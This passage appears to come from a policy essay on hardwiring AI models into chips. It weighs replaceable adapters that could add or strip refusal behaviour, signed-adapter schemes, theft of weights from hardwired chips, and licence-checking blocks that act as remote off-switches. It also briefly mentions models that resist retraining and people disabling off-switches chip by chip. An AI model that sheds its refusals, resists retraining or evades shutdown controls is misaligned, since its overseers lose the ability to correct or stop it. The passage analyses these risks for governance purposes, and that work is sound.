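Taalas's HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of replaceable weights that can alter the model's behaviour more directly. An adapter could teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but another could teach it to stop refusing. Barnett and colleagues give a low readiness rating to models that resist this kind of retraining, and hardwiring the model into a chip doesn't solve the problem if the chip accepts adapters. Leaving adapters out would prevent both kinds of retraining.

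The chip could instead be built to accept only adapters that the maker has signed. That would keep repairs possible and block most misuse, but it would bring back the problem of who holds the key. It would also do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public, since anyone could alter a copy on ordinary hardware.

Selling a closed model on a hardwired chip would put its weights at risk of theft. A GPU's owner can store weights in encrypted form, and a FlexHEG enclosure could erase the keys when someone opened it. A hardwired chip can't encrypt or erase weights that are built into its structure. Reading billions of weights from a chip would take specialised equipment and a lot of work, but all the copies are the same, so a thief would need to succeed with only one, whereas someone disabling off-switches has to start again with each chip. The factory and the mask maker also handle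 the weights before any customer does. This has not mattered so far, because anyone can download the model in the HC1, but it is a strong reason for a developer not to sell hardwired chips containing its best closed model.

Designers could add licence-checking blocks to a hardwired chip so that its maker or a regulator could withdraw it. If a serious flaw appeared, the maker or regulator would stop issuing licences and the chips would stop working within days. This would retire the faulty model but not repair it, and customers would lose the service until a replacement arrived.
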